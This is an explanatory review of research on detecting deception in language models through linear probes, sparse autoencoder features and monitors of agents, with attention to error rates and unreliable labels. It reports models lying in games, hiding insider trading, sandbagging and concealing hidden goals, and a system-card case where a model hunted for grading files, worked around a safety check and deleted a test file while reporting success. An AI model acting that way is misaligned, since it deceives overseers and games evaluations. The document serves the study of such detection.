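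Al Zami and colleagues tried to build a detector that transfers better, without using labelled lies. They asked each of several models to play deceptive and honest characters, then used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the detector. In transfer tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, its AUROC averaged 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on single datasets. It also outperformed those probes on Mistral and Gemma. On Qwen it did worse than the probes, scoring 0.453 against 0.559, and it improved little when a new prompt got Qwen to stay in character much more often.

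The persona detector's advantage also disappeared on outside data. On eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, which used models prompted or fine-tuned to lie, it averaged 0.705, while an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784. Including the models' written reasoning raised the persona detector's average to 0.799.

Even on Liars' Bench, better ranking didn't produce reliable detection at a low false positive rate. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at a 1% false positive rate. Even with cutoffs set on each dataset's own honest answers, every detector caught fewer than half of the lies, on average, on each of the four models.

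## Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features

A linear probe learns from examples of honesty and deception, so it can pick up anything that separates them, such as obedience or style. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without such examples, and a person can look up the features behind an alarm, which could make false alarms rarer or at least easier to explain. So far, SAE-based deception detectors have generally been no more accurate than probes on raw activations, and sometimes much less accurate.

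### How an SAE rewrites activations

A network's individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated inputs (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are meant to be easier to interpret, and nearly all of them are zero for any given token.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector h and computes the strength of each feature i:

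f_i = max(0, w_i·h + b_i)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector. Each feature has its own direction d_i, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the feature strengths, plus a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) also multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

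A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes each feature as a linear probe computes its score, w·h + b, but sets negative values to zero. Each feature is therefore a linear probe, but its weights are trained to reconstruct activations, without labelled lies and without any specific reward for separating lies from honest answers.

The sparsity penalty can also erase faint signals. Suppose h contains a concept with strength a, along a unit-length direction orthogonal to every other feature's. If the concept's feature has activation f, the concept adds (a − f)² + λf to the training loss. This is smallest when f = a − λ/2, or when f = 0 if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an SAE that minimized this loss would record a concept of strength 3 as 2.5 and a concept of strength 0.4 as zero. A probe on the raw activations could still use the fainter concept. Newer SAE designs avoid shrinking strong features but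 still set weak ones to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A detector that reads only the features can't use what the SAE leaves out, up to 35% of the variance.

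They also found that the less often a concept appears, the larger an SAE must be to have a feature for it. Ordinary text contains plenty of lies and discussion of lying, but probably few cases of the model itself deceiving someone strategically. An SAE may therefore learn features for deception as a topic without learning one for the model's own deception.

### How features get their labels

After training, each feature is identified only by a number. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They can then search the descriptions for words such as "deception".

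These automatic labels can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature's label, about mentions of living rooms, was correct for English text, where the feature's AUROC was 0.99. But the feature didn't fire on the French translation of "living room", and its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test into French.

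A lie detector can raise false alarms even when the feature it uses is correctly labelled. Anthropic found a feature that activates when Claude reads a scam email, presumably because it helps Claude recognise one. If a user asks whether an email is a scam, this feature may activate even though Claude answers honestly. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception but warned against reading too much into their existence, because knowing about lies is different from telling them.

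### Precision at ordinary strengths

Templeton and colleagues tested how well the labels of four features fitted the text that activated them. They took roughly 1,000 activations of each feature, at many strengths, and asked Claude 3 Opus to score the match between text and label from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched well, but weaker ones matched less well. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, also fired weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. The team chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the typical feature may do worse.

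A label based on the strongest examples therefore says little about alarms at ordinary strengths. Suppose that a feature labelled "deception" runs on a million responses, 500 of which are deceptive, and that each response's score is the feature's highest strength on any token. (The numbers are invented.)

| Highest strength | Responses | Deceptive responses | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
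| 5 to 10 | 950 | 95 | 10% |
| 1 to 5 | 19,000 | 190 | 1% |
| Below 1 | 980,000 | 170 | 0.02% |

An alarm threshold of 10 would catch only 9% of the deceptive responses, while a threshold of 1 would catch 66% with a precision of 1.7%. The label still looks right because the 20 strongest examples all come from the first row.

To measure precision, a developer can run the feature on realistic traffic, sort the responses into bands like these and check a random sample from each. Reviewers have to judge whether the model deceived someone, not whether the text is about deception. Checking the lowest band matters too, because the detector misses any deceptive responses there.

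The developer then has to weight each band by its size. If reviewers checked all 50 responses in the top band and 100 in each of the next two, they would expect to find 56 deceptive responses among 250, an unweighted share of 22%. With the correct weights, the estimated precision at a threshold of 1 is 1.7%. This estimate is rough, because finding one deceptive response in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 0.03% and 5.4%. The precision could be between 0.7% and 5.9%.

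Recall, or how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its label, is also difficult to measure. Templeton and colleagues struggled to measure it, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of such text. Many features may also represent something narrower than their labels suggest, as the living-room feature did.

### Watching features labelled "deception"

The simplest SAE detector raises an alarm when the activation of a feature with a deception-related label exceeds a threshold. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such features on a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide their faction. The prompt makes the model the secret leader of one faction and tells it to play ruthlessly to win. Other players then ask which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested in the main version of the game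 lied at least once.

The researchers examined some of these lies with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Four features stayed inactive during most of the lies, even though their labels were about deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

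A feature that rarely fires on lies can still give credible alarms if it fires even more rarely on honest text. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often these features fire on either, so their precision is unknown. The secrecy feature might also have fired on honest players, since everyone in the game has a secret role.

The four features were also mostly inactive on selected reports in which GPT-4, playing a simulated stockbroker, hid its insider trading from its managers. Gemma was reading another model's lies, so the result is weak evidence about whether the features would fire when Gemma itself lies.

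DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to control lying in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by turning more than 100 features up or down. Turning down the features with deception labels didn't stop the model from lying about its faction, whereas turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas. In a few cases, suppressing three features at once prevented a lie, but it also made the model much less coherent. These results, all from small numbers of trials, suggest that the features don't control whether the model lies. The features could still work as detectors, because a feature can correlate with lying without causing it.

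Another approach ignores the labels and looks for features that differ between deceptive and honest responses. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* reports this comparison for a model organism with a hidden objective, in which 43 features differed significantly after a correction for testing many features at once. The differences appeared when the analysis covered only the assistant's responses, but not when it averaged over the whole conversation. Some of the features reflected language patterns that the model had before its deceptive training.

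A feature can differ significantly between concealing responses and confessions and still be a poor detector. If it fired on 60% of concealing responses and 40% of confessions, a large enough sample would make the difference statistically significant, but the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. Comparing concealment with confession can also pick out features for denying things, which would fire on honest denials.

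### Training a classifier on many features

A classifier can combine evidence from many features, even if none is reliable by itself. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built such a classifier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their data came from DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 workplace scenarios, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one scenario, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The app's assistant has information that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and it either admits or denies this.

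Cundy and Gleave used SAEs whose features already had text labels, and kept the 1,598 features whose labels matched a list of keywords. The list included "deceit" and "lying", but also "truth", "evidence", "trust" and "twist". Many entries were only parts of words, so "fib" could have matched a label about fibre. They fed each feature's highest, lowest and average strength over the response into a logistic regression, for a total of 4,794 numbers per response.

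When trained on 3,250 labelled examples from DolusChat, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.903, while a logistic regression on raw activations had 0.993. The logistic regression also did much better with only 300 labelled examples, even though choosing relevant features in advance might be expected to help most when labelled examples are scarce.

Cundy and Gleave give detailed error rates for the raw-activation detector, the better of the two. The last column shows the precision these rates imply if one response in 1,000 is deceptive.

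| False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 50% | 33% |
| 1% | About 91% | 8% |
| Just over 10% | Just over 99% | 1% |

Catching nearly every lie therefore makes almost all alarms false. These rates were measured on data similar to the training set, and some are approximate. When Cundy and Gleave aimed for a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall was about 68%, well above the 50% in the first row. But they set that threshold on only about 300 examples, too few to establish such a low rate, so the true false positive rate was probably higher. They set the threshold for the 1% row the same way.

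The SAE classifier would probably do much worse at strict thresholds. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.903 implies a recall of about 31% at a 1% false positive rate. The same assumption gives 87% for the raw-activation detector, close to the 91% that Cundy and Gleave observed. At 31% recall, the SAE classifier's precision would be about 3%.

This comparison doesn't show that the SAE itself lost the information. The keyword search discarded most of the features, and the raw-activation detector read only the last token of each response instead of summarising all the tokens. In July 2026, Moustafa and colleagues ran a closer comparison, training the same kinds of probe on raw activations and on all 131,072 SAE features from the same layer of Gemma 2 27B. The table gives AUROCs on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench. The first two result columns are for logistic regressions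 trained mostly on DolusChat-style lies, and the last two are for probes trained on half of each test set.

| Type of lie | Other lies, raw | Other lies, SAE | Same lies, raw | Same lies, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
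| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The first two columns are a weak test, because both detectors are close to chance or below it on three of the four sets. The last two are more informative, and suggest that the SAE keeps most of the information about these lies but doesn't make it easier to use. The cruder difference-of-averages probe did improve on the first set, from 0.53 to 0.63. Moustafa and colleagues didn't measure false positive rates, so SAE features could still do better or worse at strict thresholds.

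Kantamneni and colleagues found little benefit from SAEs in classification more generally. They tested 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players, mostly on Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. Compared with five standard methods that used raw activations, these SAE probes did best on only 2.2% of the tasks.

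SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, mislabelled or unbalanced. In the unbalanced tests, the rarer class made up at least 5% of the examples, so they don't show how the probes would perform if deception were far rarer. On eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data, such as by being in a new language, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

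How well SAE probes appear to perform depends a good deal on what they are compared with. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each feature's highest strength across all tokens, the probes beat the standard methods, which still used only the last token, on 19.6% of datasets. That share fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a raw-activation probe that could also use every token. Another team had reported better results for SAE probes on safety datasets, but it too had compared them only with single-token probes.

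Feature labels can at least help explain an error. On a task of telling human writing from ChatGPT's, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that had an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then noticed that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. A developer who found a similar flaw in a deception detector would know to fix the training data. But the researchers could have found the flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on a large collection of text and reading what activated it.

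In one part of *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 insider-trading prompts and found that SAE features separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. The top features concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A detector built on them might well flag a legal trade that the model reported honestly.

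### Deception features in a system card

Anthropic describes using SAE features to search transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview's training in the model's April 2026 system card, a report on its testing. An automated process compared contrasting examples to find features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour. Anthropic then recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.

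Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was just reading about the concept or writing fiction. Further filtering picked out worrying behaviour, and people reviewed the most concerning groups. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for files that showed how its task would be graded, which it eventually found.

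This process suits a detector with low precision, because Anthropic doesn't treat a flag as proof. But the remaining examples can't be used to estimate how often the features are wrong. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts the system flagged or what share of them involved misconduct.

The 1% threshold also applies to each feature separately. If Anthropic watched 20 features, it would flag between 1% and 20% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, even if none of them involved deception. The exact share would depend on how much the flags overlapped.

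Features about secrecy can also fire without clear evidence that the model means to deceive. In one coding session, a safety check stopped the model from adding a dangerous permissions setting to a script. The model planned a workaround that left the user to add the setting later, and features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations fired as it wrote the plan into a comment. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into written descriptions, and its output suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features fired because the model was getting around a check, not because it believed this was wrong. The verbalizer can invent details, so this interpretation is uncertain.

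The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret. In another case, the model deleted a test file and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output repeatedly described concern about grading, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for that concern. The company suspected that its SAE might have been too small to learn one.

The system card does include a comparison with ordinary use for a different detector, the verbalizer, which Anthropic used to look for signs that the model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Anthropic found such signs in 7 of about 2,700 turns from everyday coding sessions (0.3%). In its simulated audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being tested, but that figure includes turns where the model mentioned this openly. Anthropic warned that the verbalizer's rate of spurious detections could be higher in real situations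 with higher stakes.

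## When nobody can say whether an alarm was false

To measure a false positive rate, researchers first have to decide which responses were honest. For a lie detector, that means deciding what the model believed, which they often can't do. Whether an alarm is a false positive or a correct detection may depend on whether the model believed its answer.

### Why a false statement may not be a lie

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the shortage of confidently labelled examples is the main obstacle to progress in detecting deception. They give three reasons why an apparent lie might be something else.

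The model may have learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare the model to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, a reflex is more likely.

The same doubt applies to a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely after such narrow training, so it is unclear whether a deception detector should fire.

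The model may also be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that every document was secure. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the reply reads like fiction, and the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. But the question could have made it suspicious, so its guesses are only weak evidence of what it believed while replying.

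A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. When Gemini was playing a character from MASK, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always got it to identify itself correctly. The message also worked when the prompt had said "Pretend you are" Qwen, but rarely when the prompt had simply said that Gemini was Qwen. They conclude that the direct statement probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini's claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake, and an alarm on that claim would be false.

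An experimenter who looks for knowing falsehoods instead of strategic deception doesn't have to establish the model's motive, but still has to establish what the model believes. Role-play also remains hard to classify, because when a model knows it is playing a character, it is unclear whether statements that are true for the character should count as the model's falsehoods.

### How reliable the existing labels are

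Using models trained to lie may not avoid these problems. The experimenter chose what such a model hides, but the model may not really hold the beliefs it seems to lie about. Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of those beliefs in a survey of seven families of open-weight model organisms.

| Evidence of the hidden belief | Families |
|---|---|
| Only the deceptive behaviour itself | Models that underperform unless given a password; a second set of models trained to underperform; AuditBench, a set of models with 14 hidden behaviours |
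| Tests that a learned reflex might also pass | Models that hide a secret word; models that follow an encoded instruction but deny being able to read it; models that underperform when a prompt contains certain phrases |
| Matching behaviour on new tasks | Models that assume the user's gender but deny knowing it |

Even the last family's beliefs were not very firm. On Cooney and colleagues' new tasks, an earlier model trained to believe that the user was a woman still assumed a man 23% of the time. Their own gender models made the intended assumption 60% of the time on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% on Qwen 3.6 27B. Even a firm belief would not produce 100%, because a model could complete some of these tasks without using it.

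Other labels depend on a model's answers to the same question in different settings. In one part of Liars' Bench, a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the wording is harmless. To check the labels on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's responses, Cooney and colleagues used a model trained not to refuse requests. It disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" ones.

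The source questions seem to be part of the problem. The checker flagged 20% of them as having a wrong answer key, 8% as having several defensible answers and 2% as having no correct answer. The checker can make mistakes, but the researchers' spot checks found a comparable error rate. Bad questions may be more common among the "lies" because a model's answer to an ambiguous question changes more easily with the wording. Wrong labels might also help explain why Moustafa and colleagues' probes did poorly on these questions.

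Not every version of the dataset has this problem. In another team's version, the checker rejected only one label outright, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct, though the checker also marked 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

MASK can also label a deceptive reply honest. In another of its scenarios, an assistant works for a church whose staff know about a rodent infestation. When a visitor asked about rodents, the model admitted to a "minor pest issue" but made up the claims that it was nowhere near the sanctuary and that a professional firm was dealing with it. MASK checks only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge, so it labels the reply honest. An AI judge that read the whole transcript called the reply deceptive, and Smith and colleagues often agreed with the judge when it disagreed with MASK's label. A detector that flagged this reply would be right, but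 the benchmark would count a false alarm.

Asking the model to confess doesn't settle whether an alarm was false, because some models falsely confess. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 40 questions about each of four traits it had never been trained to have. It falsely confessed on 20% of the questions about each of inventing citations, having a hidden animal-welfare agenda and flattering Anthropic researchers, and on 17.5% of those about promoting itself. Two Qwen models falsely confessed on 0 to 2.5% of the same questions. In a separate test, Llama answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective but no when asked about a secret one.

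A confession from such a model is poor evidence that an earlier denial was a lie. A model with so little self-knowledge may also sincerely deny a goal it learned in training. Five of the seven families in the survey include models built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

### What wrong labels do to the error rates

Suppose that a share q of the cases labelled honest are really lies, and that the detector catches these as often as it catches other lies. Then

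measured FPR = (1 − q)·FPR + q·TPR

If q is 1%, a detector with 100% recall and no false alarms has a measured false positive rate of 1%, and all of its apparent false alarms are correct detections. A detector with 95% recall and a true false positive rate of 0.1% would have a measured rate of 1.05%, about ten times the true rate. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the second detector's precision is 49%, but calculating it from the measured rate would give 8%.

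A larger test doesn't fix this, because the share of wrong labels stays the same. Suppose a test on 30,000 supposedly honest answers is meant to show a false positive rate of 0.01%. If just one of those answers were actually a lie and the detector correctly flagged it, the test would no longer show that rate. For comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their probes' training data are wrong, despite extensive filtering.

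Their tests of AI agents show how hard such precision is to reach. An AI judge labelled each step of a run from that step alone, and steps it could not classify counted as honest. When the researchers also gave the judge the agent's reasoning, an estimated 2.7% of the labels on one benchmark changed, compared with 1.4% when they repeated the original request. Some of these changes did not affect whether a step counted as honest. But the thresholds in these tests flag 1% of honest steps, so the uncertainty in the labels may be as large as the false-alarm rate they are used to measure.

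Mislabelled honest answers lower the measured recall in the same way. If a share r of the cases labelled as lies are honest, then

measured recall = (1 − r)·TPR + r·FPR

If every disputed label on Llama's answers to the hazardous questions were wrong, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of 66%, a false positive rate of 13%, and a balanced accuracy of 0.765.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare a new test with an imperfect established one. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived formulas that recover the new test's true error rates. The formulas require the established test's error rates and assume that the two tests make mistakes independently. Nobody knows the error rates of the methods for determining what a model believes, and those methods' mistakes may well not be independent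 of the detector's.

If a detector misses the same lies that the labels miss, it can look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* makes a similar point about medical scans, whose measured accuracy can be too high or too low depending on whether the scan and the test used to check it are wrong about the same patients. Suppose a model gives 1,000 honest answers and tells 100 lies, and its written reasoning reveals the intent behind only 60 of the lies. An experimenter who labels responses from the reasoning would count the other 40 lies as honest. Neither detector in the table flags any of the 1,000 honest answers.

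| Detector | True recall | Measured recall | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches only the 60 lies that the reasoning reveals | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Catches all 100 lies | 100% | 100% | 3.8% |

Smith and colleagues object that labels based on written reasoning give the worse detector better results, because such labels treat all unspoken deception as harmless.

### Why proving the belief is itself lie detection

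An experimenter can show that a denial is a lie only by showing that the model believes the opposite. But a method that could reliably do that would already be a lie detector, a problem Cooney and colleagues describe as a form of circularity. A test can include only lies that some method has already exposed, so it may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect. Cooney and colleagues' own model organisms have this limitation, because the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They add that making a belief visible to one method may make it easier for other methods to find.

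Training a known belief into a model doesn't avoid the problem. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested how deeply models believe false claims after training on many invented documents that treat those claims as true. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the results, this technique sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible, so the experimenter still has to check an implanted belief like any other. Checking is harder if the model also learns to hide the belief, because it may no longer show the behaviour that would confirm it.

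Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may clearly establish the fact, for example through a tool's output. The model may state the fact reliably once the experimenter removes the pressure to say something else. Or the model may have done well in training where success required learning the fact. The first kind is the least circular, since anyone can check the transcript. But a text monitor can check it too, so identifying the lies that only a white-box detector could catch depends on the other two kinds.

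Researchers who study human lie detection have the same problem. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, a review of one polygraph method, notes that studies of real suspects usually lack a reliable record of who was guilty. Confessions are a poor substitute because they may depend on the test result. If police press the suspects who fail, the guilty ones may confess, which confirms that those alarms were correct. An innocent suspect who fails and doesn't confess may never be counted as a false alarm.

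Reviewing the labels helps only if the reviewer knows more than the original labeller. In *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024) criticised a machine-learning system trained on examiners' conclusions from 2,094 polygraph recordings. The system's developers replied that they had found and corrected 30 faulty conclusions. Kotsoglou and Biedermann answered that a second examiner's view is only another opinion about the truth. The same objection applies to an AI judge that relabels transcripts by guessing what the model believed. It applies less to Cooney and colleagues' check of the answer keys, because a scientist can look up the right answer to a biology question.

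### A missed lie that may not have been a lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on Cooney and colleagues' model, which makes deliberate maths mistakes in English and denies doing so. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the strongest kind of probe flagged only 13 of the model's 282 false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may have been working as intended, because the model may not have believed during that conversation that it had a hidden goal.

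They offer two pieces of evidence. First, an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, flagged only 18 of the 282 denials at a similar threshold. Second, adding an earlier turn in which the model answered a maths question wrongly raised the probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93, perhaps because that turn gave the model an example of its own behaviour.

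Both results have other explanations. The oracle's AUROC on the original denials was 0.80, so the activations contained information about the lies that the probe did not use. The added turn also raised the AUROC on all eight models tested, including some on which the probe had already done well. And it put a wrong answer into the transcript. The probe was trained mainly on falsehoods that the conversation itself exposed, so it may have detected a conflict between that answer and the denial.

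The model's written reasoning counts against the claim that it lacked the belief. The researchers had kept only denials whose reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour, with remarks such as "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English". They removed this reasoning before running the probe on the transcript, so the belief might have been present when the model wrote the denial but absent from the activations the probe was given. Yet in another comparison, which left the reasoning in, the AUROC was still only 0.70. Elsewhere in the paper, Hollinsworth and colleagues state that this model holds its goal in every context and that its denials are therefore always lies.

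They also suggest that this model's wording may cause the probe to err. The model tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, while others write that they know or do something. Such errors would be a fault in the probe, and a weak probe explains the results at least as well as a missing belief does.

### A denial that is true for some customers

In the second case, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer some customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. One line of the system prompt states whether the customer is on the enterprise tier or the free tier. When asked new questions about chips, the model recommended Bird Labs to 158 of 159 enterprise customers and to none of 159 free ones. It denied to both groups that it had a hidden goal.

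At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the denials to free ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. The 2% for free customers is a false positive rate if they are right, but it is the probe's recall if those denials are lies.

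This interpretation has better support than the one for the maths model. The researchers trained the model to behave differently with enterprise and free customers, and it does. A password that makes the model reveal its goal worked in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations but only one of 100 free ones. Still, the probe had an AUROC of 0.745 when distinguishing denials to free customers from honest denials of other goals, so the denials to free customers look somewhat more like lies.

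An auditor who talked to this model as a free customer could get an honest denial and no alarm, even though the model misleads enterprise customers. The detector would have made no error in that conversation, but the auditor could learn little from the lack of an alarm about how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Evidence that could count against the detector

If researchers can explain any missed lie by saying that the model did not believe its statement was false, and any false alarm by saying that the model was secretly lying, no result can count against a detector. To prevent this, they need to judge the model's beliefs before they see the detector's scores, using evidence that doesn't come from the detector.

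A model's behaviour is usually better evidence than its statements about itself. Smith and colleagues suggest concentrating on beliefs that affect behaviour, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists use as a criterion for calling an internal state a belief. After the maths model's denial, an experimenter could pose as a student and ask whether to submit a hard problem in English or Spanish. If the model consistently recommended Spanish, where it doesn't make deliberate mistakes, that would suggest it knew about its behaviour in the same conversation as the denial. The detector's failure to flag those 269 denials would then be much harder to excuse.

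An experimenter could also test the explanation for the higher AUROC with a control, by inserting the same wrong maths answer before an ordinary model's honest denial. If the probe flagged that denial too, it would be responding to the wrong answer rather than to a hidden belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues' honest examples don't cover this case, because they generally follow answers on subjects where the model has nothing to hide.

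Researchers should also apply the same standard to every model. On the model trained to believe that the user is a man, the probe caught only 25% of the lies while the oracle caught 88%, so a missing belief is a poor explanation for the probe's misses there. If researchers re-examine labels only where the detector did badly, their corrections can only improve its results. Across all eight models, for example, the probe caught 39% of the lies, and leaving out the maths model after the fact would raise this to 44%. Researchers should instead review a random sample of all cases without seeing the scores, then report the results with and without the disputed cases.

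Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and only one of them has access to the detector. Without the detector, each should win half the games, so a higher win rate for the player with it would show that the alarms are informative. But the detector might raise the win rate by recognising which role in the game tends to lie, so the experimenter would have to test it on related games too. The win rate also would not measure what share of the alarms were false.

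## Error rates of probes used to monitor agents and live traffic

Disputes about what a model believes matter less when a monitor watches an AI agent, because the agent's tool calls show what it did. If an agent copies a password file the user never mentioned and then denies doing anything extra, the transcript alone shows that the denial is false.

In simulations of sabotage, the best probes trained on large, varied datasets rank steps slightly better than language models that read the same transcripts, and they cost much less to run. But sabotage is common in these simulations and the researchers set the alarm thresholds on the test data, so precision on ordinary work could be far lower. Companies that run probes on live traffic use them to pick out cases for further checks.

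### FIBS and four kinds of probe

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, compiled FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, none larger than 8,000 transcripts. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. Another 18% come from families in which models lied while playing deception games, under instructions or pressure, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports the result of an earlier tool call.

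The false statements contradict either the conversation itself or a well-known fact, so the same labels work for any competent model. That made a large dataset feasible, but it also means almost none of the training text came from the models the probes later monitored. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that most of the settings are relatively simple or unrealistic.

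In November 2026, FAR.AI followed FIBS with *SynthDeception*, a fully synthetic dataset of what it describes as realistic agent scenarios from several domains. FAR.AI tested how well probes trained on these scenarios detect deception and sabotage, and how FIBS probes perform on the scenarios as models get larger. Synthetic scenarios can widen the range of settings tested, but they can't show how often a probe flags real users' work.

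All four FIBS probes read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The last column gives their size when they monitor Kimi K3.

| Probe | What it reads | How it computes a score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token | Averages six linear probes, one per layer | 43,014 |
| MLP ensemble | One token | Averages six small neural networks, one per layer | 11.0 million |
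| EFC | Every token of the last exchange | Applies a linear classifier to averages and covariances | 5.5 million |
| Axial | Every token of the last exchange | Runs a small transformer across tokens and layers | 8.1 million |

The EFC (early-fusion covariance) probe compresses each token's activations to a few dozen numbers. It then uses the average of each number across tokens and how the numbers vary together, so it can respond to two features that tend to appear on the same tokens.

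On held-out FIBS transcripts with activations from Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and the EFC probe 0.997, while single-layer probes averaged 0.925 (linear) and 0.956 (neural network). Most of this advantage disappeared on simulated sabotage, where the four designs were within 0.05 of each other on the larger agents except Kimi K3. On Kimi K3, the axial and EFC probes scored 0.98, the MLP ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89.

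The probes kept getting better at detecting sabotage as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* had found that more examples of the same lies slightly reduced transfer to new ones. The FIBS training sets all drew equally on the same 28 families, so extra examples may help only when the training set is already varied.

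The probes score each step by the contrast between "No" and "Yes" replies to a follow-up question. In the two ensembles, each layer's score s first passes through the logistic function σ:

contrast = average over layers of [σ(s for "No") − σ(s for "Yes")]

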